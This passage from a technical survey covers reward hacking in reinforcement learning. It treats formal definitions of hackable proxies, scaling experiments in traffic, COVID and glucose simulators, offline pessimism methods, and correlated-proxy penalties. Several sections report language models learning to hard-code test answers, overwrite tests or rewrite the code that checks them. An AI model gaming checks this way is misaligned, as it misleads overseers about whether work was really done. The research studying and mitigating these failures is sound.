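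The example assumes that a pupil returns to the same state after taking the quiz. If pupils get bored and leave after the third quiz, the state description should have included how many quizzes a pupil has taken. Without it, the learner's transition estimates are wrong as well as its rewards, and the measured score will be below 9.

Agents that learned online have fallen into similar loops. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Pan and colleagues cite Atari agents in games such as Kangaroo and Bank Heist that repeated a sequence for a small reward each time.

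### Which proxies can be hacked

A designer would like to know before training whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues give an exact definition of one kind of safety. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return cannot reduce the true return.

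Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable for policies that either clean a room or don't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together but still scores lower on the proxy.

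The proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable once policies can act at random. If the true reward is 1 for every room, a policy that cleans only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, has an expected return of 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has an expected proxy return of 0.5 and an expected true return of 1.5. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

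Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. On the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a return is a sum of occupancies weighted by the rewards. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, small changes to the policy can shift its occupancy in any direction the environment permits. Some direction raises one return and lowers the other, unless the two returns always rise and fall together or one of them never changes.

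The result still holds if the set contains only policies whose return is within some small amount of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite set, such as all the deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks policies differently from the true reward, provided that at least two policies in the set have different occupancies. Fitted Q-iteration usually returns a deterministic policy, so this second result applies to its output when states and actions are finite. The designer's own proxy may still be hackable.

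The usual objection is that the definition is too strict to guide practice. A proxy that gives the robot 1 for the attic, 0.9 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen is hackable when policies can act at random, yet the policy that maximises it still cleans every room. The definition also counts pairs of policies that would never be compared in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict", using the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. The proxy would be hackable if some policy open to the agent might solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, even though no one expects the agent to find that policy. They suggest ignoring small differences in true return, or weighting policies by how likely training is to reach them.

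Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost no realistic proxy would pass. They instead propose comparing the optimised policy with a baseline policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated.

Skalse and colleagues defend a strict definition by arguing that training is unpredictable. Algorithms often settle on policies that are not optimal even for the proxy, and later improvements can suddenly change their behaviour, so a guarantee that covers only the optimal policy may not cover the one people deploy. This is a good reason to want an unhackable proxy, but it doesn't help in choosing between two hackable ones. The loss bound is more useful for that because it measures how much true reward a particular policy could lose.

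### More capable agents in online experiments

Pan and colleagues published the first systematic experiments on when hacking occurs, in 2022. They used four simulators:

- **Traffic:** the agent controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
- **COVID:** the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions each day, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
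- **Glucose:** the agent sets an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid:** the agent flies a plane in an Atari game.

They trained agents on the nine faulty proxies mentioned earlier and measured the true reward as the agents became more capable. They varied capability mainly by making the neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
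|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
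| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size. With average speed as the traffic proxy, smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars behind it. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never finished their commute. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of the drop in true reward.

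The other harmful cases were less dramatic. In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but would have angered a public that saw few signs of disease. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for a visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units.

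They also varied three other capabilities, each in one simulator. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. A larger network alone had done no harm with that kind of fault, so the count of five harmful proxies depends partly on which capability the experimenter varies. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, reduced the true reward slightly.

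A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent hacking. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined. It was positive for every proxy except average speed at the merge, and was usually still high at the end of training. The correlation describes the states that one policy visits, and a different policy can reach states where it no longer holds.

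Laidlaw and colleagues later repeated the test in three of these simulators and measured how much worse the hacking policies were than an ordinary baseline. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where less negative is better.

| Simulator | Baseline policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
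| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the roles of the two rewards in the glucose task, so their results do not directly replicate those of Pan and colleagues. The earlier study took cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, whereas in the later one the patient's health is the true reward and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. Optimising either reward harmed the other.

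Researchers are still studying sudden transitions to reward hacking. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, when hacking will become detectable in language models that learn to write code. It uses step-by-step records of training runs in which a model can pass the tests by overwriting them or hard-coding the expected answers.

All these agents learned online, so they could try stopping a car on the ramp and collect the proxy reward. An offline learner would need records of that behaviour, or a network that extrapolates to it. Laidlaw and colleagues note that human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. But drivers do pause there, and highway traffic moves freely during each pause. Fitted Q-iteration could join those pauses into a permanent stop, as it joined the quizzes. This is inferred from how the algorithm works, since Laidlaw and colleagues leave offline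 reinforcement learning to future work.

### Models trained on logs that contain hacks

More recent experiments train language models on fixed datasets that already contain exploits. The training is supervised, so the models learn to imitate the recorded responses without estimating a Q-function.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding problems whose recorded solutions hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They counted a response as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed either of two hidden ones. The model learned to hack from the recorded solutions alone, without any reinforcement learning. It hacked less when they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that would pass only the given test, then omitted that instruction when using the trained model. When every recorded solution was a hack, two of the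 four instructions they tried produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training, and all four did when half the solutions were hacks and half were correct.

Real logs are more likely to contain a few hacks than to consist entirely of them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the code that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct. A model can earn the proxy reward without solving the problem by changing the target or rewriting the check.

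They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks, so the proxy's average error on the log was 0.012, close to the 0.01 in the example above.

After supervised training on this log, the models still almost never hacked. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them online on the proxy reward. Hacking began to spread within 100 steps, and in two models it peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked 96% of the time in a final test, so the proxy's average error under that model's policy was about 80 times its average error on the log. Neither model learned to hack when trained online without the log, and only two of eight models trained this way did.

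The log affected the form of the hacks as well as their number. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the check in almost every hack, while a smaller model that had learned to hack without the log changed the target.

The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked after training on the same log, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues also tested logs of 2,000 records in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. A larger share of hacks led to earlier hacking in all three small models. In one of them, the final rate was about 80% at every share. In Qwen2.5-3B, a 5% share led to a final rate of about 19%, whereas a Qwen2.5 model of the same size had reached about 60% without a log. A log with few hacks may therefore also restrain hacking.

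These results show that training on a fixed log can prepare a model to hack, but the large increase came from online training. The filtering may explain why imitation alone had so little effect. Every record that passed the filter had a proxy reward of 1, so nothing in the log favoured hacks over honest solutions, and a model that imitates it should hack about 1.2% of the time. An offline learner that also had the failed attempts could behave very differently. If honest attempts passed 97% of the time and hacks always passed, fitted Q-iteration would estimate a value of 0.97 for an honest attempt and 1 for a hack, and its policy would hack on every problem.

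*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar amplification in a model trained on its own responses and rewarded by a second model. In one setting, defective responses were rare at first but earned high rewards, and training made them common. Excluding those responses from training let the model recover.

Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacks from the log before supervised training and then ran the same online training. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other method they tried. Filtering the log this way requires the true reward of every record, which is easy to compute for arithmetic but is missing from most logs.

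## Keeping the policy close to the data

An offline learner tends to overestimate the value of actions that the log barely covers. Dann and colleagues describe this as a kind of proxy hacking in which the proxy is the estimated Q-function, and the policy exploits it by moving into regions without data. Most offline algorithms use pessimism, which is designed to prevent this by lowering the estimated value of poorly covered actions or keeping the policy away from them. Whether pessimism also protects against a biased reward r̂ depends on what the log contains.

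### Pessimistic value iteration

The most direct method subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. With a separate table entry for each state-action pair, each round computes

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = average of [r̂ + γ × max Qₖ(s′, a′)] − c / √n(s, a).

The average is over the n(s, a) records of the pair (s, a), and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is part of the Bellman update, it also lowers the value of earlier actions, so even an action with thousands of records loses value if it leads to a state with few.

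In a one-step problem with *c* = 1, suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.7 from 400 records and another has a mean of 0.9 from 4 records. The penalties are 1/√400 = 0.05 and 1/√4 = 0.5, so the actions score 0.65 and 0.40. The learner chooses the first, although plain fitted Q-iteration would choose the second.

Jiang and Xie explain why this works. Suppose each action's true mean lies within one penalty of its estimate. The chosen action's true mean is then at least its score, which is at least the best action's score. The best action's score is at most two penalties below its true mean, so the loss is at most twice the best action's penalty. If the best action is the one with 400 records, the loss is at most 0.10, no matter how many alternatives have few records.

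Few problems have small enough tables for this. For rewards and transitions that are linear in known features, Zhang and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

Here φ is the pair's feature vector, φᵢ is the feature vector for record *i*, and λ is a small constant. The penalty is large when φ points in a direction that few records share. If every pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to 1/√(n + λ), which is almost the count-based penalty.

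### Penalties without counts

Neural networks rarely see the same state twice, so popular algorithms avoid counting. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the regression in each round. In a simple version, it minimises

α × [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y)²,

where *y* is the usual target. The added term pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the log. With a table, the result is

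Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = y(s, a) − α × [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1],

where π_b is the behaviour policy. Suppose the doctors treated 10% of unwell patients, the current policy treats all of them, and α is 0.1. The value of treatment falls by 0.1 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 0.9 and the value of waiting rises by 0.1. The penalty depends on an action's share of the records in a state. Multiplying the log by ten with the same shares leaves it unchanged, unless the designer also lowers α.

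Implicit Q-learning, or IQL (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It estimates the value V(s) of each state from recorded actions alone, using a lopsided regression, and puts V in the target in place of the maximum:

- V minimises the average of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where the weight *w* is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below.
- Q minimises the average of (r̂ + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a))².

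With τ = 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the Q-value of the best recorded action. Suppose a state's records show two actions with Q-values of 0 and 1, and τ is 0.9. If the actions are equally common, V is 0.9. If the better one makes up only 10% of the records, V is 0.5, so a rare good action raises V less than a common one. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β × (Q − V)). When the two actions are equally common, the policy chooses the better one 95% of the time with β = 3 and 57% of the time with β = 0.3.

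Behaviour regularisation penalises the policy directly. In each state, it chooses the action probabilities that maximise the expected Q-value minus α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the behaviour policy. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / α).

The clinic treated on 20 of the 920 unwell days in its 1,000-day log, or 2.2%. The true Q-values are 18 for treating and 17.2 for waiting. With α = 1, the new policy treats 4.7% of the time, and with α = 0.1 it treats 98.5% of the time. An action that never appears in the log keeps a probability of zero at any α. Fujimoto and Gu (2021) use a simpler penalty for continuous actions, the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

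### A biased reward with plenty of records

Suppose the mean of 0.9 in the one-step example comes from a biased proxy, and the log has 400 records of that action instead of 4. The penalty drops to 0.05, so the action scores 0.85 and beats the accurately rewarded action, which scores 0.65. The calculation would be the same even if the first action's true mean were 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' penalty also does not depend on the rewards.

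The penalty also fails to prevent the quiz loop in the tutoring example. With 1,000 recorded quizzes and *c* = 1, it subtracts only 0.03 from the proxy reward of 1 for each repeat.

CQL and behaviour regularisation discourage any action that is rare in the log, so they may suppress a rare exploit even when the log contains thousands of records of it. They suppress a rare but effective treatment just as strongly. The designer can set the penalty weight α to block the exploit and allow the treatment only if they know which rare action is the exploit.

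### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can produce a good policy even from a wrong reward if the log is selective. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on logs whose rewards they had replaced with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI choose the policy with the best value under the most pessimistic Q-function that roughly fits the data. The decision transformer predicts the next action from past events and a desired return, and it has no setting for pessimism.

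One dataset came from a mediocre policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The recorded behaviour scored 44.3 on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Trained on this data, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with negated ones. The recorded robot stayed up for an average of 457 out of a possible 1,000 steps. The robot trained with negated rewards, which penalised it for staying up and moving forward, stayed up for 998.

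Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so the robot stays balanced throughout most of any long recording. In this log, it was also hopping forward. A policy that avoids unrecorded situations therefore has to keep hopping.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and describe it as an implicit constraint. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, whatever the reward column contains:

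maximise the proxy return Ĵ(π), subject to π never visiting a state-action pair that is absent from the log.

The degree of pessimism can determine whether the learner stays within the data. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A policy that stays within the data forever gets a negated reward of −1 at every step, for a return of −10. Another policy gets 1 for two steps and then leaves the data. If the learner values unrecorded states at −10, the worst possible return, it estimates the second policy's return as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (−10) = −6.2 and prefers that policy. If it values them at −20, the estimate falls to −14.3 and it prefers the first. In their experiments, Li and colleagues let the estimates of ATAC and PSPI fall to twice the worst possible return.

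The constraint also applies to the whole future, so it is stronger than copying recorded actions. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration solved the task with all three wrong rewards because it gave the lowest value to paths where the recordings ended. A policy trained to imitate the recorded actions failed because some of them led to places where the recordings ended.

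### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias and define it for a log and a set of possible reward functions. Each reward function in the set has one or more policies that maximise it while staying within the data. If the worst of these policies, across all the reward functions, falls short of the best true return by ε, the log is 1/ε-positively biased. The full definition also allows for policies that are only approximately optimal or occasionally leave the data.

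Suppose the clinic's log covers both waiting and treatment, and the only possible wrong reward is the complaint-based one, which scores a waiting day as 2. As before, a learner that maximises that reward waits forever and loses 8 in true return, so the log is 1/8-positively biased. If the log contained only patients treated at once, every policy within the data would have a return of 18, and the bias would be infinite.

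Li and colleagues prove that three situations create positive bias:

- The best policy produced all the records.
- The wrong reward differs from the true one only by potential-based shaping.
- Longer recordings come from better behaviour, as when a supervisor stops a robot before it does damage.

Records from an expert who occasionally makes a serious mistake do not guarantee positive bias. A policy that imitates the records would make the mistake as rarely as the expert did, but a learner with a wrong reward might choose it every time. The quiz loop is similar because it never leaves the recorded states and so fully satisfies the constraint.

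### Results by dataset

The table gives ATAC's scores on seven of the 15 logs of simulated robots. "Medium" logs come from one mediocre policy. "Medium-replay" logs contain everything an agent did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" logs mix mediocre and expert behaviour.

| Log | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
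| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

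Wrong rewards lowered scores only slightly on the medium logs of Hopper and Walker2d, the two-legged robot. The drop was larger on the replay logs, which contain varied behaviour, so a policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. Even so, ATAC scored far above the recorded behaviour on the replay logs.

HalfCheetah has no falls and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length carries no information. Trained with wrong rewards on the medium log, ATAC did little more than imitate the recorded behaviour. On the medium-expert log, it did worse than the recorded behaviour, because mediocre and expert running both stay within the data. A more varied log therefore raises the best score achievable with the true reward, but also lets a wrong reward do more harm.

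The other algorithms differed widely in how much the reward affected their scores. On Hopper's replay log, CQL scored 79.7 with the true reward and at most 7.6 with a wrong one. The decision transformer scored between 62 and 64 on Hopper's medium log whatever the reward, perhaps because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

One choice in the experiment makes the results look more general than they are. In the Hopper and Walker2d runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the records in which the robot falls. If they had kept those records, the data would have included lying on the ground, a state in which a policy could remain forever. Deleting them steers the learner away from falling, which is part of what the true reward would have done.

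Deleting the falls also distorts the comparison for some algorithms. On Walker2d's medium log, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong rewards. But it scored 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were deleted, so the deletion alone could account for the drop. ATAC's score with the true reward barely changed when the falls were deleted, from 86.8 to 86.4.

Li and colleagues also tuned the algorithms' settings, including the degree of pessimism, for each log and each reward by measuring true performance. Someone with only a proxy can't do this. The tuning was noisy, with two training runs per setting. PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning on Hopper's medium-expert log with random rewards, but only 58.8 over the ten final runs.

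Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with random disturbances. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC succeeded in about 73% of trials when trained with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards, 73% with random rewards and 71% with negated rewards. Imitation succeeded in 71%, so even the true reward added little. IQL's success rate varied more, falling from 69% with the true reward to 56% with the negated one.

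These logs also show which attempts succeeded, even though the recorded rewards are wrong. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that an episode ends, with a marker in the log, when the arm reaches its goal. They note that without the marker every recording would last 500 steps and the log would generally have no positive bias.

If a log contains only safe states, a policy that stays within those states should be safe too. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 logs of simulated vehicles, deleted every record with a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest with the true reward. ATAC met the safety limit on nine logs. The best specialised algorithm for each log met it on seven, even though these algorithms used all the records and were given the limit. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's safety cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

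### The wrong-reward test

A high score on a benchmark may show only that its log is selective. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They estimate a log's positive bias as

J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J\* is an estimate of the best possible true return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If normalised scores stand in for returns and 100 for the best, ATAC gives 100 / 8.5 = 11.8 for Hopper's medium log and 100 / 59 = 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert log. A score of 90 on the first log is weak evidence that an algorithm makes good use of rewards. The same score on the second is much stronger evidence.

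The test is less informative about a particular proxy, because none of the three wrong rewards resembles a plausible mistake. A log could pass the test with all three and still fail with a proxy that rewards one harmful habit recorded in it. Designers can add such proxies to the test. They also need a way to measure true returns, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a hospital.

A selective log can also give the policy a bias the designer doesn't want. If loan officers rarely approved applicants from one neighbourhood, a pessimistic policy trained on their decisions will tend to reject those applicants too. Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards may not easily correct such a bias.

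### Correlated proxies

Li and colleagues' guarantee depends mainly on the data and can hold even when the reward is badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead assume that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy ρ-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is ρ > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

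Their guarantee depends on how far the new policy's occupancy d^π departs from the base policy's occupancy d^base. They measure this with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average under π of [d^π(s, a) / d^base(s, a)] − 1.

The ratio is the same one that the concentrability coefficient uses, with an average in place of the maximum. Let G be the gain in average true reward over the base policy and Ĝ the gain in average proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

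G ≥ (1/ρ) × [Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The standardised proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can raise its proxy score by increasing the remainder alone, without earning any more true reward. But changing the occupancy can shift the remainder's average by at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ², so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

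The bound motivates maximising the average proxy reward minus λ × √χ², with λ equal to √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Suppose the doctors in the clinic treat a patient on about 1.1% of the days when the patient is unwell, so that their occupancy is 90% waiting, 1% treatment and 9% well days. Over these days, the complaint-based proxy has a correlation of 0.35 with the true reward. Waiting forever raises the average proxy reward from 1.98 to 2 but lowers the true return from 10.8 to 10, so it counts as hacking. The penalty for waiting forever is 0.06, three times the gain of 0.02, and the regularised learner keeps the doctors' policy.

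The learner avoids the loss of 0.8 but never finds the much better policy of treating at once. No other penalty weight would help, because the proxy ranks policies lower the more they treat. Below a weight of 0.06 the learner waits forever, and above it the learner keeps the current policy.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this trade-off by screening records instead of penalising distance. When a new record has a surprising reward, their method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the record and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the record if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The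 method needs a starting set of records without hacks, because otherwise its estimates could count a hack as an improvement.

### Occupancies or actions

Behaviour regularisation compares the learned policy's actions with the base policy's in each state, which is easier than comparing their occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. Small changes in actions can add up to large changes in the states a policy reaches. In their glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

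They also prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because it grows faster when a policy visits rare pairs. If a policy goes from visiting a pair 10 times as often as the base policy to 100 times as often, the logarithm of the ratio, which KL uses, doubles, but the ratio itself, which chi-squared uses, grows tenfold.

They tested both choices on a chatbot, in a grid world, and in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators described earlier. For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

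| Domain | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The chatbot's whole response is a single decision, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Without any penalty, the chatbot's true reward fell to 9.16.

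The occupancy penalty prevented hacking in all four other domains. In traffic and glucose, it closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it closed only 11%. A penalty that compared only the states visited did somewhat better there, reaching −10.68 with chi-squared and −10.24 with KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights for each method and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer who knew the true reward well enough to do this would have less need for a proxy. But the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the action penalties, which is more encouraging for practical use.

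### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the true reward as an adversary's choice. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula. With the true reward scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a policy's gain over the base policy is at least

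G ≥ ρ × Ĝ − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − Ĝ²).

Here the true reward is ρ times the standardised proxy plus a remainder, and the adversary chooses the remainder to hurt the policy as much as possible. The next table compares the two bounds for a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations.

| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
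| 9 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 16 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The exact bound is never lower than the older one, but both are positive exactly when Ĝ is greater than √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). The newer method therefore can't certify an improvement for any policy that the older bound doesn't already certify. Its advantage is that it ranks policies more accurately by their worst case.

Both methods assume that someone knows the correlation and that the base policy visits every pair the new policy might visit. If the base policy never visits a pair, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, and the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues also offer a version that makes the stronger assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy is most exposed to. When they evaluated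 policies on features missing from training, this version's advantage shrank, while the general method's performance barely dropped.

In their experiments, the new policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising, since the new method optimises the worst case. In another test, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The general method had a higher average and a lower variance than the older one across a wide range of those levels.

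Part of the improvement comes from better estimates of the occupancy ratio. Both methods train a classifier to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original program trained this classifier too little, so its policies still visited pairs that the base policy never did. Training the classifier longer greatly reduced those visits and also improved the older method's worst-case returns.

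The correlation is still hard to choose. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, a method that doesn't require the true reward. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But each value defines a different set of possible rewards, so the worst cases come from different sets, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful. A designer could instead estimate the correlation by obtaining true rewards for a random sample of the log.

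Both methods also run the current policy during training to see which state-action pairs it visits, and this is impossible with a fixed log. An offline version would have to estimate the policy's occupancy from the log, and the estimate would be least reliable for the rarely recorded pairs that the penalty is meant to keep the policy away from.

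## Learning or correcting the reward from limited feedback

Pessimism about values does not correct a biased reward if the log contains many records of the harmful action. Correcting the bias requires outside information about the true reward, and designers can rarely get much of it. They may be able to pay for a few hundred accurate labels, find an expert to demonstrate the task, or ask people which of two outcomes they prefer.

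### A pessimistic reward model

Suppose a designer can obtain true rewards for a small share of the records. A model fitted to those labels can fill in the rest, but it will be too high for some unlabelled actions, and the learned policy will favour them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a model that errs on the low side:

r̃(s, a) = max(0, φᵀθ̂ − α × σ(s, a)), where σ(s, a) = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

Here φ is the pair's feature vector, θ̂ holds the fitted weights, and α sets the size of the safety margin. Λ is the matrix from their penalty on values, but summed over only the labelled records, so σ is large when few of them resemble the pair.

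If every pair has its own feature and the small constant in Λ is 1, σ is 1/√(n + 1) for a pair with *n* labels. Suppose α is 1 and every label is 1. With three labels, the fitted reward is 0.75 and the margin is 0.5, so the model assigns a reward of 0.25. With 99 labels, it assigns 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. With no labels, it assigns 0, as zero-labelling does.

If the labels are true rewards, possibly with random noise, then with high probability r̃ never exceeds *r* and falls short of it by at most 2 × α × σ. With no overestimates, the earlier bound on the loss in true reward keeps only the average underestimate under the best policy. Zhang and colleagues' two-term bound, mentioned earlier, is

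Γ(D) + 2α / (1 − γ) × √(average of σ² under the best policy).

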